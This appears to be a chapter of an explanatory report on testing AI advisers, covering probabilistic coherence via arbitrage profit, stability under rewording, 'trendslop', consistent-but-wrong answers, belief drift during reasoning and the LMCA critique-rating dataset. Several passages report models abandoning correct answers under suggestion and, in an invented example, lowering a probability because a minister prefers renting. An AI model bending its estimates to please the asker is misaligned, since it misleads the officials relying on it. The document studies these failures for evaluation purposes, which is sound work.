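Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The first constraint means the bettor makes at least t in every outcome. The second caps the total stake at 1, because otherwise the bettor could multiply any guaranteed profit without limit. This is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

For the memo, the best stakes are one third on tighter limits and one third against each of the two parts. These stakes guarantee a profit of 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033, per unit staked.

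We can also show that no other bets do better. If we raise the probability of tighter limits by 0.033, to 0.433, and lower each of the parts by the same amount, to 0.317 and 0.117, the three figures become coherent, so no bettor could profit from them on average. Changing a price by 0.033 changes the profit on a bet by at most 0.033 per unit staked, so nobody could have guaranteed more than that against the original figures. Andrews and Sarkar prove the general result that the arbitrage profit is the smallest amount x such that the stated probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most x.

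The score depends on which questions the evaluator asks, and adding questions can raise it but never lower it, so comparisons between advisers are fair only on the same set. Large sets are also hard to check exactly, because 20 unrelated yes-or-no events can combine in more than a million ways. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large set. In practice, evaluators check many small groups of questions.

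Paleka and colleagues use a different betting market, in which the profit depends on the logarithm of the probabilities. A bettor who moves an event's price from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. For a question and its negation, with stated probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This market's logarithmic formula penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. If one forecaster gives 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its negation, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01, both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's formula gives both pairs 0.05. The logarithmic formula gives about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second, because the second forecaster puts the chance that the event won't happen at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other. If that outcome would be a disaster, the difference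 could decide whether a government prepares for it.

Small violations are common, so Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the first of those two cases. The memo's three figures would give a profit of about 0.0085 in this market and so pass. An evaluator who counted only failed checks would miss this error, which any reader can find by adding two numbers. It is better to look at the size of the violations as well.

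### How coherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each pairing a company's shares with a date between August and December 2025. The models saw the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and estimated probabilities for the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events (such as "in the first or third range"), and asked for the probability of each event in a separate session.

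The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than much newer and stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, far too little to explain even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

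The researchers then varied the questions for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. It was less coherent when questions connected two stocks or several days, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Strategic advice may have the same problem, because its important questions usually connect several events.

The researchers also added a note from the person asking that should have made no difference, for example that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism about the stock and a remark that the person's gut feeling was around 70%. A forecaster might reasonably give some weight to another person's optimism, but its probabilities should still fit together afterwards. Incoherence also rose when the prompt included a relevant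 news headline.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence fell almost to zero. This matches what Filbry and colleagues found within single conversations. Random variation between sessions explains little of the difference, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repeats.

The method also works on forecasts that nobody can score for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on a single trading day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, the arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the profit for next-day returns.

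### Whether coherent advisers are more accurate

A government cares about coherence mainly because it might indicate accuracy. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked the 15 models in their test by coherence and by Brier score, which measures accuracy, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score.

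However, the models' accuracy varied little, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Giving each of the four ranges a 25% chance, which requires no knowledge and is perfectly coherent, would have scored 0.214, slightly better than the least accurate model. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, and a model with little useful knowledge can still lose accuracy by giving probabilities that contradict each other. This may partly explain the high correlation, which could be weaker on questions where forecasters differ more in what they know. Some of the newer models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

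Paleka and colleagues tested the link on a wider range of events, using forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. The table shows how strongly violations of each rule in their logarithmic market correlated with the Brier score. A positive figure means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
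| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Only the two conditional checks were strongly related to accuracy on both sets of questions. One possible reason is that a model can often satisfy the negation rule by subtraction, while the conditional rule requires it to judge how one event affects another. An evaluator with time for only a few checks on the memo should therefore start with the conditional ones.

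The last row weakens the case for using coherence to measure forecasting skill. A model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as all ten coherence checks combined. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation between the two. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) also reports that several kinds of inconsistent behaviour were not strongly correlated with how closely a model's stated confidence matched how often it was right (its calibration).

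Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more coherent also makes it more accurate, using a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the system generates logically linked questions and asks GPT-4o-mini all of them, including the original. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn the most guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It can repeat the process on its own corrected answers. The system became more coherent on the rules used for the corrections, but did not reliably become more coherent on other rules or more accurate.

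Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-4. When they instructed it to write down the opposite question and answer both together, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. Large violations of Bayes' rule, which connects P(A given B) with P(B given A), went from 58.8% to 68.6%, a change they do not consider significant.

This is surprising, because correcting incoherent probabilities is mathematically guaranteed to help. Dragonevskiy restates the result that moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers their average Brier score, whatever happens. But the improvement can be tiny. For the memo, the nearest coherent figures are the 0.433, 0.317 and 0.117 derived above. If limits tighten and renters lose access, the correction lowers the average Brier score of the three forecasts from 0.268 to 0.267. Most of the memo's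 error in that case comes from giving low probabilities to events that happened, which no coherence check could have revealed. The guarantee also covers only the average over the linked questions, so any single answer may get worse.

### How a forecaster can be coherent and wrong

Coherence rules only constrain how an adviser's answers relate to each other, so an adviser can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is absurdly dogmatic, but its probabilities, which are all 0 or 1, fit together, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

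Suppose a second adviser tells the government that export limits will certainly not tighten. It assigns a probability of 0 to tighter limits and to each of the two parts, so its arbitrage profit is zero, compared with 0.033 for the memo. If limits then tighten and renters lose access, its average Brier score on the three forecasts is 0.667, worse than the incoherent memo's 0.268. A government that had chosen between the two on coherence alone would have followed the less accurate adviser.

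A forecaster can also pass consistency checks without giving useful forecasts. As Paleka and colleagues note, someone who answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation and expected evidence rules and passes any check that rewords a question. A wider set of checks helps, because the same forecaster would fail the "but" rule on the memo's questions, since 0.50 does not equal 0.50 + 0.50. However, no set of consistency checks will catch the dogmatic adviser.

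Both problems can appear when developers train for coherence. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model with a penalty equal to the profit that an ideal bettor could make against it, alongside ordinary training on facts. The median violation of the negation rule on new statements fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some of the failed models gave everything a probability near 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer corresponded to the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers prevented the collapse in most later runs. That remedy needs ground truth, so developers can't apply it directly to conceptual questions.

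Dragonevskiy also found near-zero incoherence in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, before any such training. The model was nearly certain on most items, so part of its apparent coherence came from overconfidence. Evaluators should report an adviser's confidence alongside its coherence score, because a good score is harder to earn with moderate, varied probabilities than by answering 0 or 1 to everything.

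### Preferences and conceptual questions

Preferences, such as the memo's ranking of its three options, can be incoherent too. An evaluator can ask the adviser in separate sessions whether it would build or rent, rent or wait, and build or wait. If it prefers building to renting, renting to waiting, and waiting to building, its preferences form a cycle. A government that followed them would pay a little to switch from waiting to renting, a little more to switch to building, and more again to return to waiting. Paleka and colleagues suggest extending their checks to such preferences, because someone could exploit a cycle much as a bettor exploits incoherent probabilities.

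A check on three options is weak because an adviser who chose at random in each pair would avoid a cycle 75% of the time. The evaluator can strengthen it by adding options, such as sharing a centre with a neighbouring country, or by repeating the test on many decisions.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a benchmark by Cooper and colleagues, applies both kinds of check to conceptual questions. Each item requires a model to give probabilities or preference orderings, and tests whether they obey a logical constraint. For example, a claim must be at least as probable as that claim combined with another. A model that gives "humans have free will and deserve blame for their actions" a higher probability than "humans have free will" has made a mistake whether or not humans have free will, which nobody can settle.

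AI models wrote the benchmark's nearly 14,000 constraints, which fall into 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then reviewed and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards their Conceptual Reasoning Index. On this index, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would get close to 100.

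They regard inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. But consistency doesn't show that the reasoning is trustworthy, for the same reason as with forecasts. An adviser that rigidly applied one mistaken moral theory to every case could be perfectly consistent, while a more thoughtful one that gave weight to several theories might sometimes contradict itself.

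### What a failed check proves

If the linked questions are sound, a failed check proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. It also doesn't prove that the adviser lacks knowledge of the subject or that its recommendation is bad.

Answers may be inconsistent because of the questions themselves. If one question asks about limits tightening "by 2029" and another about limits tightening "during 2029", the answers can differ without any error. Answers can also differ because of unstated assumptions. For example, the main supplier might be less likely to raise its prices if the government announces that it will build its own centre, and the AI may assume that announcement in one session but not in another. The evaluator should state such assumptions in every question. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and still warn that some may have had more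 than one plausible reading.

A violation may also come from random variation, the wording, or the way the evaluator extracts the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) separated these explanations in a test of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev answered ten questions about each item: three for each label (whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did) and a final multiple-choice question.

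Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. The researchers repeated every question and found that random variation in the answers would have produced a gap of only 0.013. However, "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event in this test, and Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average. Part of the apparent logical failure may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing.

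The extraction method mattered even more for Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that Li and colleagues tested on the same items. When they measured probability by how likely the model was to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word, its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 0.74 on average. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities, the average total was 1.05. An evaluator who used only one method would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the model's bias.

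Passing one check is also poor evidence of passing the others. Jev came fairly close to satisfying the negation rule, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, because its probability for each label was slightly too high. Similarly, the probabilities for five scenarios in a strategy memo could each look reasonable but add up to more than 1.

For the government, the importance of a failed check depends on which figure is wrong. On the figures used earlier, losing access would cost £800 million and building costs £300 million more than renting. The expected loss from renting stays at £280 million if the 0.40 probability of tighter limits should be 0.50, or if the mistake is in the 0.15. But if the 0.35 probability of losing access should be 0.25, the expected loss falls to £200 million. To justify building, ministers would then have to value greater certainty and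 the engineers' training at a combined £100 million or more, instead of £20 million.

To help locate the mistake, the evaluator can ask the adviser, in several new sessions, how likely renters are to lose access if limits tighten. An answer near 0.88 fits the 0.40 and the 0.35, which suggests the 0.15 is wrong. An answer near 0.70 suggests the 0.40 is wrong, and one near 0.63 suggests the 0.35 is wrong. Ordinary variation between sessions could hide the difference between 0.70 and 0.63, so the evaluator should also ask the adviser to explain how it arrived at each figure.

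## Checking whether an answer survives rewording

An adviser may also give different answers to the same question. Suppose an official asks how likely export limits are to tighten by 2029 and gets 0.40, while a colleague asks in slightly different words and gets 0.60. Each answer can be coherent, since each fits with a matching probability that limits don't tighten, but the government doesn't know which to use. The adviser lacks *stability*, which means giving the same answer when only irrelevant details of the wording change. An adviser that repeats the memo's figures of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 in every session is stable but still incoherent, because the figures contradict each other.

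### The procedure

Stability alone is easy to achieve, because an adviser that recommends building to every government will never change its answer. An evaluator therefore has to look for two faults. *Unwanted movement* is a change in the answer when nothing relevant has changed, and *unwanted stillness* is the same answer when something important has changed. A test for both has five steps:

1. Ask the original question about ten times in separate sessions, to measure how much the answer varies by chance.
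2. Write versions that should not change the answer, for example by paraphrasing the question, reordering the options, translating everything, or hinting at what the asker wants to hear.
3. Write versions that should change it, for example by reversing a fact on which the recommendation depends, and record in advance how the answer should move.
4. Ask each version as often as the original, again in separate sessions.
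5. Compare the answers with the original ones, and count both faults.

Repeating each wording matters because chance variation can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose an adviser recommends building 90% of the time, whatever the wording. An evaluator who tries four rewordings once each has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one answer other than building, and could wrongly blame the wording.

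Reordering the options is easy and often revealing. Columbia Business School reports that its professors Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia found that ChatGPT overwhelmingly favours the first option in a prompt. Adding irrelevant personal remarks to the prompt is also worth trying, since they made one model's probabilities less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's test.

### The memo under six prompts

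Suppose the evaluator asks the adviser six versions of the government's question, ten times each. The invented results below show the most common ranking and the average probability that limits tighten and rented capacity becomes unavailable.

| Prompt | Ranking | Probability of losing access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Build, rent, wait | 0.35 | |
| Paraphrase | Build, rent, wait | 0.34 | Stable |
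| Options in reverse order | Build, wait, rent | 0.35 | Slight unwanted movement |
| Translation into French | Build, rent, wait | 0.36 | Stable |
| Official says the minister prefers renting | Rent, build, wait | 0.22 | Unwanted movement |
| A treaty exempts the country from export limits | Build, rent, wait | 0.33 | Unwanted stillness |

The minister's preference could legitimately change the ranking, because the recommendation depends partly on what the government values. But it isn't evidence of what foreign governments will do, so it can't justify lowering the probability from 0.35 to 0.22. Using the earlier figures, that change reduces the expected loss on renting from £280 million to £176 million. A minister who read only the second version would think the numbers independently supported renting.

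The treaty removes most of the risk that justified building, so the government would be paying £300 million extra for little more than the engineers' training. The adviser still recommends building and barely changes its probability. Its recommendation apparently doesn't depend on the main reason it gave, which is a worse problem and one that paraphrasing alone would not have revealed.

### How much wording changes advice

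A 60% chance that a treatment succeeds is the same as a 40% chance that it doesn't. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such descriptions alike. They wrote 240 high-stakes decisions about health, finance, careers and legal rights, and gave each one four different probabilities of success. Seven models then answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

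Stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure. An evaluator who counted only complete reversals would have judged the models very stable, but a government might drop a project after a "no" and investigate it further after an "uncertain".

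In a smaller test with three models, the researchers also repeated identical prompts. Answers varied much less between repeats than between the two descriptions. Converting the probabilities to one standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. Officials can do something similar by always giving the adviser both figures.

In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured how often models changed their answers and how often they kept them, using up to 600 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers suggested a wrong option when a model answered correctly and the right option when it answered wrongly. The table shows five of the ten models they tested, all either small or well behind the current leaders.

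| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Accepted a valid correction | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o-mini would rank first in this table if the test covered only resistance to bad suggestions, but it also rejected about two thirds of valid corrections. SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, including the bad ones, so it would come first on openness to correction alone. Strategic questions have no known right option to suggest, so an evaluator has to use changes like the treaty instead.

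Reversing facts in both directions is best, because an adviser may respond more to bad news than to good. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found this in tests on intensive-care records, where models reacted more to worsening breathing than to a matched improvement. The models' new estimates also depended heavily on earlier ones. Raising the earlier estimate of a patient's risk from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence unchanged, raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable if the earlier estimate contains useful information. But when seeing a previous judgement changed a model's estimate, the change more often reduced accuracy than improved it. An evaluator should therefore not show the adviser its first memo when testing how it responds to the treaty.

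### How widely a recommendation holds

Advice can stay the same under every paraphrase and still be wrong in a more specific case. Building might be right for most mid-sized governments but wrong for one with very expensive electricity. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, test for this in four stages. They repeat the question, reword it without changing the decision, narrow the context, and finally broaden it or move to a related one. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two stages gets the lowest grade, regardless of the later results.

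The test used 100 everyday choices between two options, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got the lowest grade on 25 questions and passed every stage on 36. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got the lowest grade on 81 and passed every stage on 15.

A change at the third stage can be useful. If the adviser stops recommending building when the evaluator specifies expensive electricity, the government knows to check electricity prices before it builds. Even variation between repeats can help, because it may mean that the options are nearly equal. For six of the seven models, grades tended to be higher on questions where people also agreed more, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. This is evidence that the test detects close calls, although people can agree on a bad choice.

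The adviser's stated confidence does not replace the test. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence, and both changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found a similar difference between confidence and stability inside models. The researchers used a model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to a statement, and how often that probability stayed high when they combined the statement with others the model did not reject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, among statements assigned equal probability, the less stable ones moved more when challenged. The method needs access to the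 model's internals, which a government usually lacks.

### The trendslop study

Some strategic advice hardly changes even when the client does. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, an article in Harvard Business Review, tested seven leading models on seven common business choices:

- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
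- centralise or decentralise
- focus on the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- change radically or incrementally
- offer something distinctive or compete as a commodity
- automate work or use AI to augment workers

*AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, explains that the researchers varied the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the form of the question. On most choices, the models consistently favoured the same option. They recommended distinctive products, augmentation and long-term thinking almost regardless of the company. The models clearly differed from one another only on whether to explore or exploit. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, which can leave a company without clear priorities.

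Romasanta and colleagues call this advice "trendslop" and attribute it to the positive associations that words like "augmentation" have in the models' training data. Accounts of the study's size differ. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations across the seven models, while Winsome Marketing describes more than 15,000 trials of reworded prompts on ChatGPT-5 alone. Both say that better prompts did not remove the preferences. According to the Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a newsletter, detailed information about the company shifted recommendations by only about 11%.

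These models would have scored very well on a test that only reworded the questions. But giving every company the same answer is a fault only if some of them needed a different one. Long-term thinking may be right for most firms, so the best evidence would come from cases where it is clearly wrong, such as a company that will run out of cash within weeks. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, models favoured the long term even where short-term measures could be critical for survival.

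*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a small replication that found more flexibility. In 240 runs on four of these choices, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both responded strongly to context, and GPT-4o sometimes reversed its recommendation completely when given specific details about the organisation. The replication averaged ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt, so it is weak evidence against the larger study, but it suggests that the result depends on which details the prompt includes.

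The government can run a similar test. "Build your own computing centre" may be the fashionable answer in 2026, so the evaluator could ask the adviser about a country with little electricity, few engineers and a guaranteed foreign supply. If the adviser still recommends building, its advice to the government deserves much less weight.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

Many systems use stability as a sign of quality when nobody knows the right answer. They ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, or discard answers that change. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions with known answers, three from professional exams and one that requires calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing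 it, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text.

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, scoring at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical answers to every version. In 77.7% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all the variants. Raising the threshold to perfect consistency only reduced the share of all answers that were consistent but wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%.

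The 60% figure can make consistency look less useful than it is, because about 90% of all answers were highly consistent. The researchers' counts imply that 33.7% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 5.8% of the consistent ones, so inconsistency is a strong warning sign. Consistency is only mildly reassuring, since discarding the inconsistent answers would reduce the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

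Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If its errors are random each time, the majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time. But if it gets the same 30% of questions wrong every time, every vote is unanimous and its accuracy stays at 70%. Pooling worked well for Doshi and colleagues partly because their models' individual verdicts varied so much, so there was plenty of random error to remove.

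Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 items on which both of their models were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the models had failed independently. Nee and colleagues estimate that the seven older models in one part of their study were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The most common answer among the seven was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best single model. Giving more weight to reliable models raised accuracy to 96.2%, but the researchers needed known answers to work out which models were reliable.

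Models also agree on questions of judgement. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. Of the answers that named a way to invest $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund. That may be good advice, but the agreement doesn't amount to 65 independent opinions in its favour. If three models all recommend that the government build, they may have learned from the same articles.

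Agreement between a model's work and its own review of that work can be a bad sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether they had succeeded. The models whose reviews agreed with their work more often also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but a government should not treat this kind of agreement as a reason to choose a model as an adviser.

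### Beliefs that drift as the adviser reasons

Another test looks at how an adviser's probability changes while it thinks. If the adviser could predict that an hour of reasoning would raise its estimate from 0.40 to 0.50, it should already say 0.50. A rational estimate can rise or fall as reasoning proceeds, but not in a direction that anyone could predict from the estimate itself. This follows from the same principle as the expected evidence rule. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*, and write the condition as

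E[b₁ − b₀ | b₀ = p] = 0 for every p

Here b₀ is the probability before a step of reasoning, b₁ is the probability after it, and E is the average over many questions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to one question, and notes that this property guarantees the model's probabilities will converge to a limit.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a measurement by fitting a straight line across many questions:

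b₁ − b₀ = M × b₀ + c + error

The slope M is the score, and c is a constant. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's initial estimates become more entrenched. If M is 0.10 and two estimates start at 0.30 and 0.80, the gap between them grows on average from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A model judge read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. When a single model reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on contested opinions. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. When two copies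 of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

In forecasting, higher entrenchment scores went with worse Brier scores, which suggests that entrenchment is a sign of poor reasoning. The researchers found no such link for academic papers, and they could not check for one in contested opinions, where drift was greatest. The three negative scores all came from the paper decisions when models were told to stick to their initial views. That instruction should have increased entrenchment, so the result raises doubts about the measure. Part of the drift may also come from writing style. If a model starts with cautious language and later states the same view more plainly, the judge may record growing confidence.

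An adviser can score zero without reasoning well. It scores exactly zero if it never changes its probabilities, however much evidence it ignores. It also scores zero if it raises every probability by 0.10, because the constant c absorbs a uniform shift. An evaluator should therefore report the average change and the typical size of changes alongside M. The test also needs many questions, since a single rise from 0.40 to 0.50 in the forecast about export limits could be a reasonable response to a good argument.

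## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

An adviser can pass every coherence and stability check and still support its recommendation with bad arguments. An evaluator has to read and rate the memo's arguments to know whether it makes a good case for building.

Cooper and colleagues think rating arguments is easier than rating the recommendation. They argue that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is, especially if they see it next to the claims it responds to. They add that rating one quality of an argument, such as its relevance, is sometimes easier than giving it an overall mark.

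Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects that it can't handle cases with infinite amounts of well-being. Supporters and opponents of the theory can agree that Bob's objection is solid if Alice made no exceptions, and nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues also observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important.

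### The LMCA dataset

The researchers used this idea to build a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item contains a text that states or argues for a view (the *position text*), a critique of that text, and expert ratings of the critique. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. In September 2025 the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded it to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

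Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The researchers generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and selected those on which the judges disagreed, plus some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the rating was right. The model-written critiques are therefore harder to judge than a random sample would be.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes.

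| Dimension | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
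| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough for Z. Completely refuting X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. A critique that made X only half as likely would have a strength of 0.5, and the product would be about 0.17.

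To reach an overall rating, raters start with the product of the centrality and strength scores, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Cooper and colleagues compare raters on the product instead of the two separate scores because the same flaw can often count as either low centrality or low strength.

The rubric also has rules for common kinds of empty criticism. A critique gets a strength of 0 if the critic only reports that most philosophers reject a view. It also gets a 0 if the critic says that a policy could have downsides but doesn't name any, because anyone proposing the policy would already know that. The researchers call such a point "priced in". If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

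### Two similar critiques with opposite ratings

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements can never logically imply a moral one. One position text tries to bridge this *is/ought gap* with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look factual, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion that follows from them is moral.

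Two of the critiques in the dataset are that the argument is valid but doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". The first is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports a belief, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The second is that premise 2, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

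The two critiques start with nearly the same words and reach the same verdict on the argument, so an evaluator who looked only at their conclusions would have given them the same score. All three raters gave both critiques the maximum score for centrality, but the strength scores differed.

Claude Opus 4 rated the weaker critique 0.9. It reasoned that premise 1 covertly introduces a moral claim through the content of the belief, but that reasoning confuses reporting a belief with endorsing it. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a verdict without much thought. Worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures but not all.

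### Scoring a judge by its ranking

Once experts have rated the critiques, researchers can test a model judge by comparing its ratings with theirs. The average squared difference is a poor measure for this because a judge can do well on it without telling good critiques from bad ones. In the 2025 dataset, the average overall rating was slightly above 0.3, and only a few leading models did better than a judge that gave every critique that score.

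Cooper and colleagues therefore use a *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which tests whether the model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. For two critiques i and j, where the expert's rating rᵢ is higher than rⱼ:

loss = (rᵢ − rⱼ) × e

Here e is 0 if the model also rates i higher, ½ if it rates them equally, and 1 if it rates j higher. The error is the loss averaged over all pairs of critiques of a position, then averaged over positions.

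Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C ratings of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43, and two models rate them as follows:

| Model's ratings of A, B, C | Loss on A and B | Loss on A and C | Loss on B and C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.307 |

The first model swaps two critiques that the expert considered almost equal, which may not be a mistake. The second misses the only strong critique, and its error is 46 times as large.

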